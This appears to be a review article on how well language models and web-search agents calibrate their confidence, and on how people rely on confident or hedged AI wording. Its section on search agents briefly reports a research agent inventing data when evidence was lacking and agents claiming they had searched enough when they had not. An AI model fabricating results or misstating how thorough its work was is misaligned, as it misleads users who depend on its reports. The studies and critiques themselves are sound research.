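| After an unrelated conversation | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% |

The partial solutions within each row are identical, so the added text raised confidence without changing the work. About 24 news articles of 500 words each fill 16,000 tokens, so a system that reads many web pages could easily reach that length.

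The result comes from one model and does not by itself establish overconfidence. Models solve most MATH-500 problems, and even a 7-billion-parameter model got 95% of them right in the same paper, so a higher rating may sometimes have been more accurate. But a rating that depends on how much Shakespeare comes before the problem is a poor guide to whether a particular solution is right.

The added text also made checking less effective. The researchers took the solutions Gemma had written with Shakespeare in the context and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." With the plays still there, this raised accuracy on the Olympiad problems from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone. Qwen 3.5 gained less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, compared with 74.5% on the problems alone.

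Telling the models to reason more thoroughly had mixed results. With Shakespeare in the context, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.9%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. The researchers also trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples that included irrelevant text. After that training, adding text barely shortened the model's reasoning but still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%. Shorter reasoning therefore cannot be the only reason a longer context lowers accuracy.

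Rodionov and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Du and colleagues (2025) that long contexts can lower a model's performance even when it retrieves the relevant text perfectly. Performance could drop even when Du and colleagues forced the model to attend only to the relevant tokens.

A model can dismiss a passage of Shakespeare much more easily than a news article about the right subject, and Olympiad problems need far more reasoning than looking up the year a museum opened. In ordinary searches, the loss from a longer context could be smaller for simple facts. It could be larger when sources disagree, because the model then has to compare them and check its conclusion. An additional document helps only if it contains enough useful evidence to outweigh any such loss, and a copy of a document the model has already read adds no evidence.

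## Do models that search the web for themselves know when they are right?

On hard questions, most models that search the web state far more confidence than their accuracy supports, although a few are close to calibrated. Calibration can improve when a search finds a reliable page with the answer, because accuracy rises toward the model's already high confidence. When the right page is hard to find, confidence often stays high anyway.

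### How an agent selects its own evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher or a retriever chose the documents. A search agent is a language model that chooses its own. It writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. If $h_{t-1}$ is the context before step $t$, the agent bases its next query $a_t$ on that context, and the search returns documents $d_t$:

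$$h_t = (h_{t-1}, a_t, d_t).$$

Plain RAG makes one search, usually with the question as the query. An agent's later queries depend on what it has already read and guessed, so a wrong guess can shape the evidence the agent collects next.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of questions about Korea. To find a particular song, an agent needed to identify a television drama and then search its soundtrack. It started from the lyrics instead, settled on the wrong drama, and returned a song from that drama's soundtrack. After an agent commits early like this, its later searches stay close to the candidate it chose, and it treats conditions it has not checked as satisfied, so the final answer can appear well supported.

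Copied pages can also mislead an agent, both by making a claim look better supported and by keeping the agent from finding the page that would correct it. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured how often three agents deferred to a claim that other pages repeated. With one copy of the claim, 53% to 72% of runs reached the primary evidence. With eight copies, only 20% to 31% did, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped early. In the eight-copy runs, agents deferred to the claim 70% to 85% of the time when they missed the primary evidence and 25% to 34% of the time when they found it.

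Agents often misjudge when to stop searching. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that in 76.5% of runs trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence. In the shopping tasks of *CAVEAT* (2026), agents frequently stated that they had searched enough, in both failed and successful runs. In all 50 runs of the hard version that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Agents also make the opposite error. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), they rarely stop querying a source after judging it useless.

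Finally, an agent may report information it did not find. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Step Deep Research, that invented data to complete the required structure when it lacked evidence.

### Judging how certain scientists are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report the largest improvement from search in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many statements in its reports with the authors' level of confidence. The researchers collected 8,094 of these sentences, removed the labels, and asked models whether the label on each of 300 test sentences had been low, medium, high or very high.

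| Model | Right labels, no search | Right labels, with search | Average bias, no search | Average bias, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 89.3% | +0.066 | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 88.3% | +0.265 | +0.097 |

The bias is how much too high the model's labels were on average, on a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). Three people without expertise in climate science got 36.2% of the labels right.

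The researchers also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could spend on reasoning, without search. It got 41.7% of the labels right with no reasoning and 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens. Accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On average, its labels were 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens.

A second test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of evidence that they cause cancer. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the model's ratings went from 15.6% to 35.6% too high at 320 tokens.

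Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration. The accuracy figures support this less strongly than their conclusion suggests. Each climate figure is based on 300 sentences, which gives a margin of error of more than five points either way, and 35.7% was the lowest result among many reasoning budgets. The increase in overconfident ratings is more convincing because it appeared in both subjects.

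However, "calibration" in this study means agreement with the experts' labels. The researchers did not ask how sure the models were of their own answers, and a model can be certain that the IPCC gave a statement low confidence. The study therefore shows a large gain in accuracy but does not measure calibration in the usual sense. Such a gain could still improve calibration. If a model were always 95% sure of its label, the rise in accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% would cut its overconfidence from about 46 points to 6.

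The task also suits search unusually well. Each test sentence came word for word from a public report, which prints the correct label in brackets after it, so a search for the sentence could return the label. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the gain to better access to evidence, but they report no check on whether the models had found the labels. Looking up an answer in an authoritative source is a good use of search, but many questions have no such source, or the user's wording does not lead to it.

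### Questions built to resist a quick search

OpenAI's BrowseComp, published in 2025, contains 1,266 questions with short answers that are difficult to find but easy to check. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 similar questions in Chinese. They started from an answer, wrote clues to it, and revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google.

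| System | Web search | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 23.2% | 59 |
| DeepSeek, Deep Think mode | Yes | 7.6% | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 8.7% | 72 |
| DeepSeek, standard mode | Yes | 4.8% | 66 |
| Doubao, standard mode | Yes | 18.7% | 37 |
| Doubao, Deep Search mode | Yes | 26.0% | 61 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 42.9% | 9 |

Zhou, Leon and colleagues conclude that search increases calibration error, because DeepSeek-R1's rose from 59 to 65 points, and they report that OpenAI found the same trend in BrowseComp. But search probably did not make R1 more confident. If R1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search (23 + 59) and 73% with it (8 + 65). Its confidence then fell by about nine points, while its accuracy fell by 16. DeepSeek's standard mode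 doesn't fit the trend if it ran on DeepSeek-V3, as seems likely, because search then lowered its calibration error from 72 to 66 points.

The researchers suggest that unreliable pages overrode R1's existing knowledge. But the comparison has other problems. DeepSeek's product searched only once, on questions chosen because a quick search would fail. Also, only the models without search were told to give a specific answer from their own knowledge instead of declining.

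Searching more did not reliably improve calibration. Doubao's Deep Search mode was more accurate than its standard mode but much more poorly calibrated. OpenAI Deep Research got more than half the questions wrong, yet its calibration error was only nine points, so its confidence must have been low on many of the questions it missed.

Products differ in both their models and their search engines. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving every agent the same 830 questions and the same 100,195 documents. It compared BM25, an older search method that matches words, with a modern embedding model. Its calibration errors are calculated with a different benchmark's method, so they can be compared with one another but not directly with the figures above.

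| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Calibration error, BM25 | Calibration error, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |

Better search made all nine agents with confidence figures more accurate and reduced calibration error for all but o3 and Qwen3-32B. Calibration error depended more on the agent than on the search method. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was over three times Claude Opus 4's with BM25 and over four times with embeddings.

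GPT-4.1's main problem was finding the evidence. Using embedding-based search, it retrieved 37% of the documents needed to support the answers. When the researchers gave it all of those documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly.

Chen and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, and their results complicate the climate study's conclusion. When gpt-oss-20B searched with embeddings, raising its effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13% to 35%. Its calibration error fell from 36% to 28%. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, the error hardly changed with embeddings and rose slightly with BM25. Extra reasoning may improve calibration when it leads to useful searches, but the larger model's results show that it doesn't always.

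### Search tools and checking tools

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether overconfidence depends on the kind of tool an agent uses. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, either a search tool for factual questions or a program that ran Python code for mathematics problems. In each case they compared the model working from memory, the same model prompted to use the tool, and a version trained to use it. The table gives average confidence on the questions that all three got wrong:

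| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Each row compares the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the changes. Search made the model surer of its wrong answers, while code made it less sure. But search also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% with the trained version.

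Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search usually returns something even when the results don't answer the question. The agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

Bayes' rule makes this explanation precise. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and a search returns text that seems to support it 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Finding such text should raise the probability that the answer is right only to 53%. Checking the answer with a program that passes right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time is much more informative, because a pass raises the probability to 75% and a failure lowers it to 12.5%. An agent becomes overconfident if it treats the search result like a passed check.

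Consistent with this account, *SMARTCAL* (2024) reports that a model tended to state 80% confidence whenever it had used its search tool, which suggests that searching itself determined the figure.

But Xuan and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by comparing confidence after failed and successful code runs, or after useless and useful searches. They also used different questions for the two tools, and confidence on the mathematics problems started near 97%, so it had little room to rise. Models can also detect some useless results. Llama, for instance, abstained on every question when given off-topic passages. The explanation is therefore more plausible for pages that closely resemble an answer than for search results in general.

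Code did not make the agent well calibrated either. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. On the two AIME sets, which contain hard competition problems, the trained agent got fewer than 20% right and had an ECE of about 0.69.

### Confidence before and after the answer

Some of the overconfidence may arise after the search has ended. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small search agents for their confidence after each retrieval and again after the final answer. In all four versions they tested, confidence was better calibrated (had a lower ECE) after the last retrieval than after the answer, although the agent had received no new evidence in between. Confidence after the answer was sometimes slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

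A possible reason is that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests. If the search results alone caused the overconfidence, the agent should be just as overconfident before writing its answer as afterwards.

Ordinary training for search agents does little to discourage this. One common method, Search-R1, rewards right answers and gives an abstention no more credit than an error. *EchoSpec* trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on questions whose evidence had been deleted. The model abstained on 47% of them before the training and on between 3% and 14% afterward.

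Rewarding honest confidence works better. Xuan and colleagues used a reward under which any right answer scored above any wrong one, and confident errors scored lowest. On short factual questions, this cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE from 0.610 to 0.192, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. The agent still wasn't told during search whether its answers were right, so the search results must have contained information about reliability that ordinary training had left unused. A simpler reward based on the Brier score reduced ECE to 0.027, but accuracy fell to 21.2%. Under that reward, a wrong answer at 0% confidence scored as well as a right answer at 0%, which weakened the incentive to be right.

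Xu and colleagues instead make the agent bet its confidence $c$, which it wins if the answer is right and loses if it is wrong. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,c-(1-p)\,c=(2p-1)\,c.$$

An agent gets the most from this reward by stating the highest possible confidence whenever $p$ is above one half, and the lowest whenever it is below. The researchers limit the values that count to between 0.1 and 0.9, but an agent that is 60% likely to be right still gets the most reward by claiming 90%. The reward trains an agent to separate good answers from bad ones more directly than it trains the agent to give percentages that match its chance of being right.

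In practice it helped with both. Compared with training for accuracy alone, it cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's average ECE across eight question sets from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised its AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712. The agent's Brier score improved from 0.497 to 0.220, but an agent that always gave its overall accuracy of 37.5% as its confidence would have scored 0.234.

### Research agents in 2026

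Larger and newer agents are still overconfident on hard searches, by widely varying amounts. Lee and colleagues gave them 300 Korean questions and up to ten searches for each:

| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Mean searches, right answers | Mean searches, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 |
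| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate agent but far from the best calibrated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had less than half the calibration error of GPT-5.4-mini at almost the same accuracy. The study did not test the agents without search, so it can't show how much searching contributed to their overconfidence. It does show that models newer than the small ones in the tool experiment are also overconfident.

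All five agents in the table searched more on questions they failed, often using nearly all of their budget. A long search is therefore weak evidence that the final answer is wrong, even if no single result shows that it is. An agent could lower its confidence accordingly.

Lee and colleagues also gave 60 questions to four Korean speakers. An AI agent had written half of the questions to be difficult for models. The speakers had 30 minutes for each question and could use search engines but not language models.

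| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 |
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 |

When they gave an answer, GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time and the people were right 56% of the time. The people left most questions unanswered because they ran out of time, so the figures don't clearly show which was more willing to admit ignorance. GPT-5.5 gave nearly three times as many correct answers as the people did, and more than three times as many wrong ones.

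## Do people rely more on an answer because it sounds confident?

When researchers change only the wording, people rely far more on an answer that begins "I'm sure" than on one that begins "I'm not sure". They also treat an answer with no such phrase as confident. Whether this harms them depends on how well the wording matches the answer's chance of being right, and for many models the match is poor.

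A model's most confident answers may also be its best, so a study that only observes which answers people accept can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. The most useful experiments keep the content the same and vary how confident the answer sounds.

### A few opening words

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people chose to rely on an AI agent in a trivia game, depending on the phrase that introduced its answer:

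| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect only four people's responses. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from so few people. However, the phrases at the top hedge twice, with "not sure" and "maybe", and a single hedge might put off fewer people.

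Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar game. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the beginning of the AI's response, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the AI's answer, so they couldn't judge whether it was plausible. This isolates the effect of the wording very well but probably exaggerates it, because participants had almost nothing else on which to base their choice.

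Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on expressions of strong certainty. "I'm sure" may remind a reader that the claim could be doubted. Models rarely describe their confidence unless a user asks them to, so their answers usually take the form of plain statements, which people tend to rely on heavily.

### Strong wording and wrong answers

Rathi and colleagues gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages to find out how often confident wording accompanies errors. The prompt contained ten examples, half worded with certainty and half with doubt, to make the models express some degree of confidence. People rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the phrases of the two Llama models. "I think" counted as weak, "It is most likely" as moderate and "I am 100%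 sure" as strong.

The table compares the errors with reliance in the game. The researchers left Mandarin out of the game because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
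| Strongly worded responses that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-4o's wording gave some indication of whether its answers were right. It got 19% of English questions wrong overall, but only 11% of those it answered with strong certainty. It used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, which implies that it did so for roughly 46% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B's tone was almost useless as a guide to accuracy, since the model was wrong on 41% of English questions overall and 38% of those where it sounded certain.

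The researchers multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to get what they call overreliance risk. For GPT-4o, this is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are projections, because the error rate comes from one set of questions and the reliance rate from another, and no participant saw a wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that people would rely equally on right and wrong answers with the same wording. It covers only strongly worded answers, so it doesn't account for how often a model gives them.

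### The same hedge in another language

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers commonly use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" even in ordinary statements, while German and Mandarin speakers use more expressions of certainty. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with hedges in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong wording in 53% of its German answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers.

Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and had each person play half the game in English and half in the other language. The Japanese speakers relied more on responses in Japanese than on comparable ones in English, whether the wording was weak, moderate or strong, so more hedging may not protect Japanese readers. People relied on French phrases about as much as on English ones, and somewhat less on strong wording in German than in English.

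The researchers conclude that readers discount Japanese hedges, which fits Bayes' rule. If a speaker hedges 90% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a reader is right to give it little weight. But discounting hedges can't explain why reliance on strong wording also rose in Japanese. The participants may have been more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese for some other reason.

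### What a reader infers from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could judge from a chatbot's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. The study used three models that are now old and took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

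The table compares the model's confidence with the participants' estimates. The last two columns show the results when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | AUROC, model | ECE, people, ordinary explanation | AUROC, people, ordinary explanation | ECE, people, matched wording | AUROC, people, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.150 | 0.694 |
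| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.593 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated the two fairly well. People were also much too confident in the two older models' answers, but for GPT-4o mini their calibration was only slightly worse than the model's own.

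Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o mini got 63% of the test questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. A participant who expected the usual accuracy would have been 22 percentage points too confident even if the wording had no effect. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The published AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, which would put people at a disadvantage if they often gave round numbers, but the researchers may have counted ties in the usual way and simplified the formula in the paper.

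In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and a single sentence with no reasons. Different participants saw different versions for the same question and answer. For all three models, people were more confident in the answer when the stated certainty was higher.

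Tone may not account for all of that effect. When a model had to explain why it was unsure, it often added reasons for doubt. For one question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5's short, unsure explanation of answer A ended by stating that the correct answer was D. The single-sentence versions avoid this problem because "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" differ only in expressed confidence.

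People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. The long explanations had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones 24 to 34 words, and the single sentences about nine. The extra length did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Readers may therefore take length as a sign of knowledge even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

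The researchers then estimated what would happen if wording followed the model's internal confidence. They already had ratings of each question with different wordings, so they kept only those in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Both calibration and sorting improved for all three models, as the table shows.

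The researchers chose these cutoffs to give good results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new questions. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, people reading GPT-3.5's explanations still had an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. But this was a simulation, and nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to use its hedges better.

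### From confidence to decisions

Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence gave participants a better sense of when to doubt them, but it did not make participants' own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice tests, Steyvers and colleagues also asked people to choose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

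One would expect this when people don't know the subject and can't look anything up. A reader who learns that answer A is doubtful still has no reason to prefer B. Hedges are more useful when the reader can search further, ask someone or put off the decision.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents that the system had based its verdict on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

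| | AI certainty above 50% | AI certainty below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants used the AI's verdict | 62.6% | 46.5% |
| Participants' confidence in their own decision, out of 7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Stated certainty was associated with a 16-point difference in what people did, but only a quarter-point difference in how confident they felt. The effect on confidence was small, though chance alone would very rarely produce it (F(1,207) = 27.9). A study that measured only feelings could have missed most of the change.

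The design implies that the eight claims were evenly divided, with half the verdicts wrong at each level of certainty. If so, high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right than the others, and people gained nothing by using more of them. Certainty influenced people's decisions but didn't override everything else they read. They still used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, probably because they could check the documents.

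The experiment does not isolate the effect of certainty as cleanly as the trivia games do. Each combination of high or low certainty and a right or wrong verdict had only about two claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves. The percentages were also hard to interpret. The system's verdict on a claim about windmills was "False, with 31% certainty", which a reader could reasonably take to mean the claim was probably true. The figure was based on how spread out the model's probabilities were over three labels (true, false and not enough information), so it was not simply the chance that the verdict was right.

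One group received explanations of why the system was more or less certain, another received explanations of its verdict, and a third received neither. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they used the AI's verdicts or in how confident they were. They used 32%, 39% and 36% of the wrong verdicts, respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. The percentage shown next to the verdict seems to have mattered more than a written explanation, but the study did not test this, because every group saw the percentage.

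Written hedges can affect people's decisions. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." in an experiment that Warren and colleagues cite as evidence that expressing uncertainty reduces over-reliance. But the same hedges may lead people to reject right answers.

### An overconfident assistant that still helped

In a forecasting experiment from November 2023, an assistant designed to be overconfident improved people's accuracy. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights on the last day of the year. Participants could consult one of three assistants as they worked:

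- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. These included starting from how often similar events had happened and giving a range of likely outcomes.
- GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often such events usually happen.
- An older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts. This was the control.

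The table shows the average error size relative to how widely the control group's errors varied on each question. Lower values are better.

| Forecast | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants and refugees reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
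| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar-rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The superforecasting assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, with no reliable difference between them. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, so the superforecasting assistant did better, but the overconfident one still beat the control.

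This is good evidence that an overconfident assistant need not leave people worse off than a weak one that offers no forecasts. Even a biased forecast can give someone a useful starting point on an unfamiliar subject. For example, someone with no idea how many planes fly in a day may gain a lot from a number of roughly the right size.

The study by Schoenegger and colleagues is weaker evidence about confident wording, because the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants gave different numbers and reasoning, and the control gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked each assistant directly for the number of migrants and refugees, the superforecasting assistant's answer was 20% too high and the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high. To isolate the effect of wording, they would have had to present the same forecast with different levels of certainty.

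The scoring also leaves out much of the harm that overconfidence could do. It measures how far a person's best estimate was from the truth, but not how sure they were of it. Somebody who took a forecast of 100,000 flights as certain would get the same score as somebody who treated it as a rough guess, though the first might make a much riskier decision. The researchers also limited the influence of extreme errors in all three groups, although they had planned to do so only in the control group. This was reasonable because a few huge numbers could otherwise dominate the averages, but it means that a rare and disastrous forecast would hardly show in the results.

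### When confident wording does harm

A simple calculation shows how the effect of wording depends on where a model uses it. Suppose readers accept a share $h$ of confidently worded answers and a smaller share $l$ of hedged ones. The model uses confident wording for a share $c_R$ of its right answers and $c_W$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{over-reliance} = l+(h-l)\,c_W,$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = 1-l-(h-l)\,c_R.$$

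The difference between how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones is

$$(h-l)(c_R-c_W).$$

This difference is zero if the model sounds confident as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Its tone then changes how many answers people accept but doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference is also zero if readers ignore the wording, because then $h=l$.

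This example uses the model from the first section, which gets 64 of 100 answers right, and the acceptance rates for "I'm sure it's" (88%) and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" (4%). The last row describes a made-up model that sounds sure on 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

| Wording | Right answers accepted, of 64 | Wrong answers accepted, of 36 | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
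| Sure every time | 56 | 32 | 88% | 12% |
| Unsure every time | 3 | 1 | 4% | 96% |
| Sure on a random half | 29 | 17 | 46% | 54% |
| Sure more often when right | 46 | 11 | 29% | 29% |

When every answer is hedged, readers accept almost no wrong answers, but only because they accept almost no answers at all. They lose some time if they can easily look everything up; otherwise, they lose the benefit of 61 right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones.

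The best wording depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose accepting a right answer gains one point, accepting a wrong one loses $k$ points, and rejecting an answer scores zero. When $k$ is below about 0.5, always sounding sure scores highest, because avoiding errors saves too few points to make up for the right answers people would reject. When $k$ is above about 4.7, always hedging scores highest. Between those values, wording that varies with correctness does best, even though this model's confidence is far from a perfect guide.

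These figures depend on readers responding to a phrase the same way no matter how often they see it. If readers learn to ignore a hedge that comes with every answer, $l$ will rise toward $h$, and the model will no longer have a phrase that warns them about a doubtful answer.

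## What does having an AI answer do to people's own confidence?

People who can see an AI's answer are much more confident in their own responses and much less likely to say "I don't know", even when the AI is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from questions researchers chose because the AI would get them wrong, so it can't show how often trusting an AI is a mistake. In another kind of task, where people form their own judgement before getting advice, they give the advice too little weight.

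### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, for example by leaving the answer blank or writing "I don't know". A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

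The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, but participants never saw its name. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, because a model trained mostly on text would probably invent answers about them. In Study 1a, one group could send each question to the model before answering and the other group had no AI. About one request in ten failed, so from Study 1b onwards the AI groups saw one of three prerecorded replies to each question. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

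| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
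| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, wrong answers rose from 55% of all responses without the AI to 89% with it. Participants may have got even the few right answers mostly by copying the AI rather than from their own knowledge. Two of its 18 recorded replies wholly or partly matched the scoring key (a green turtle, and a white uniform with blue trim), so a person who copied every reply would have scored about 6% to 11%.

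Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 for people who had no AI and 75.9 for people who could consult it. If we read the scale as a percentage, the first group was overconfident by two points and the second by 66. People who declined a question probably gave it a low rating, which would pull down the first group's average. But even if they rated every declined question at zero, this would explain only about five points of the 46-point gap in confidence.

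Asking people to rate their confidence may also have made them more willing to guess. Without AI or money, participants declined to answer 17% of the questions in Study 2, compared with 32% to 44% in the other studies. The researchers suspected that the rating scale was the reason, and dropped it from Studies 3 and 4.

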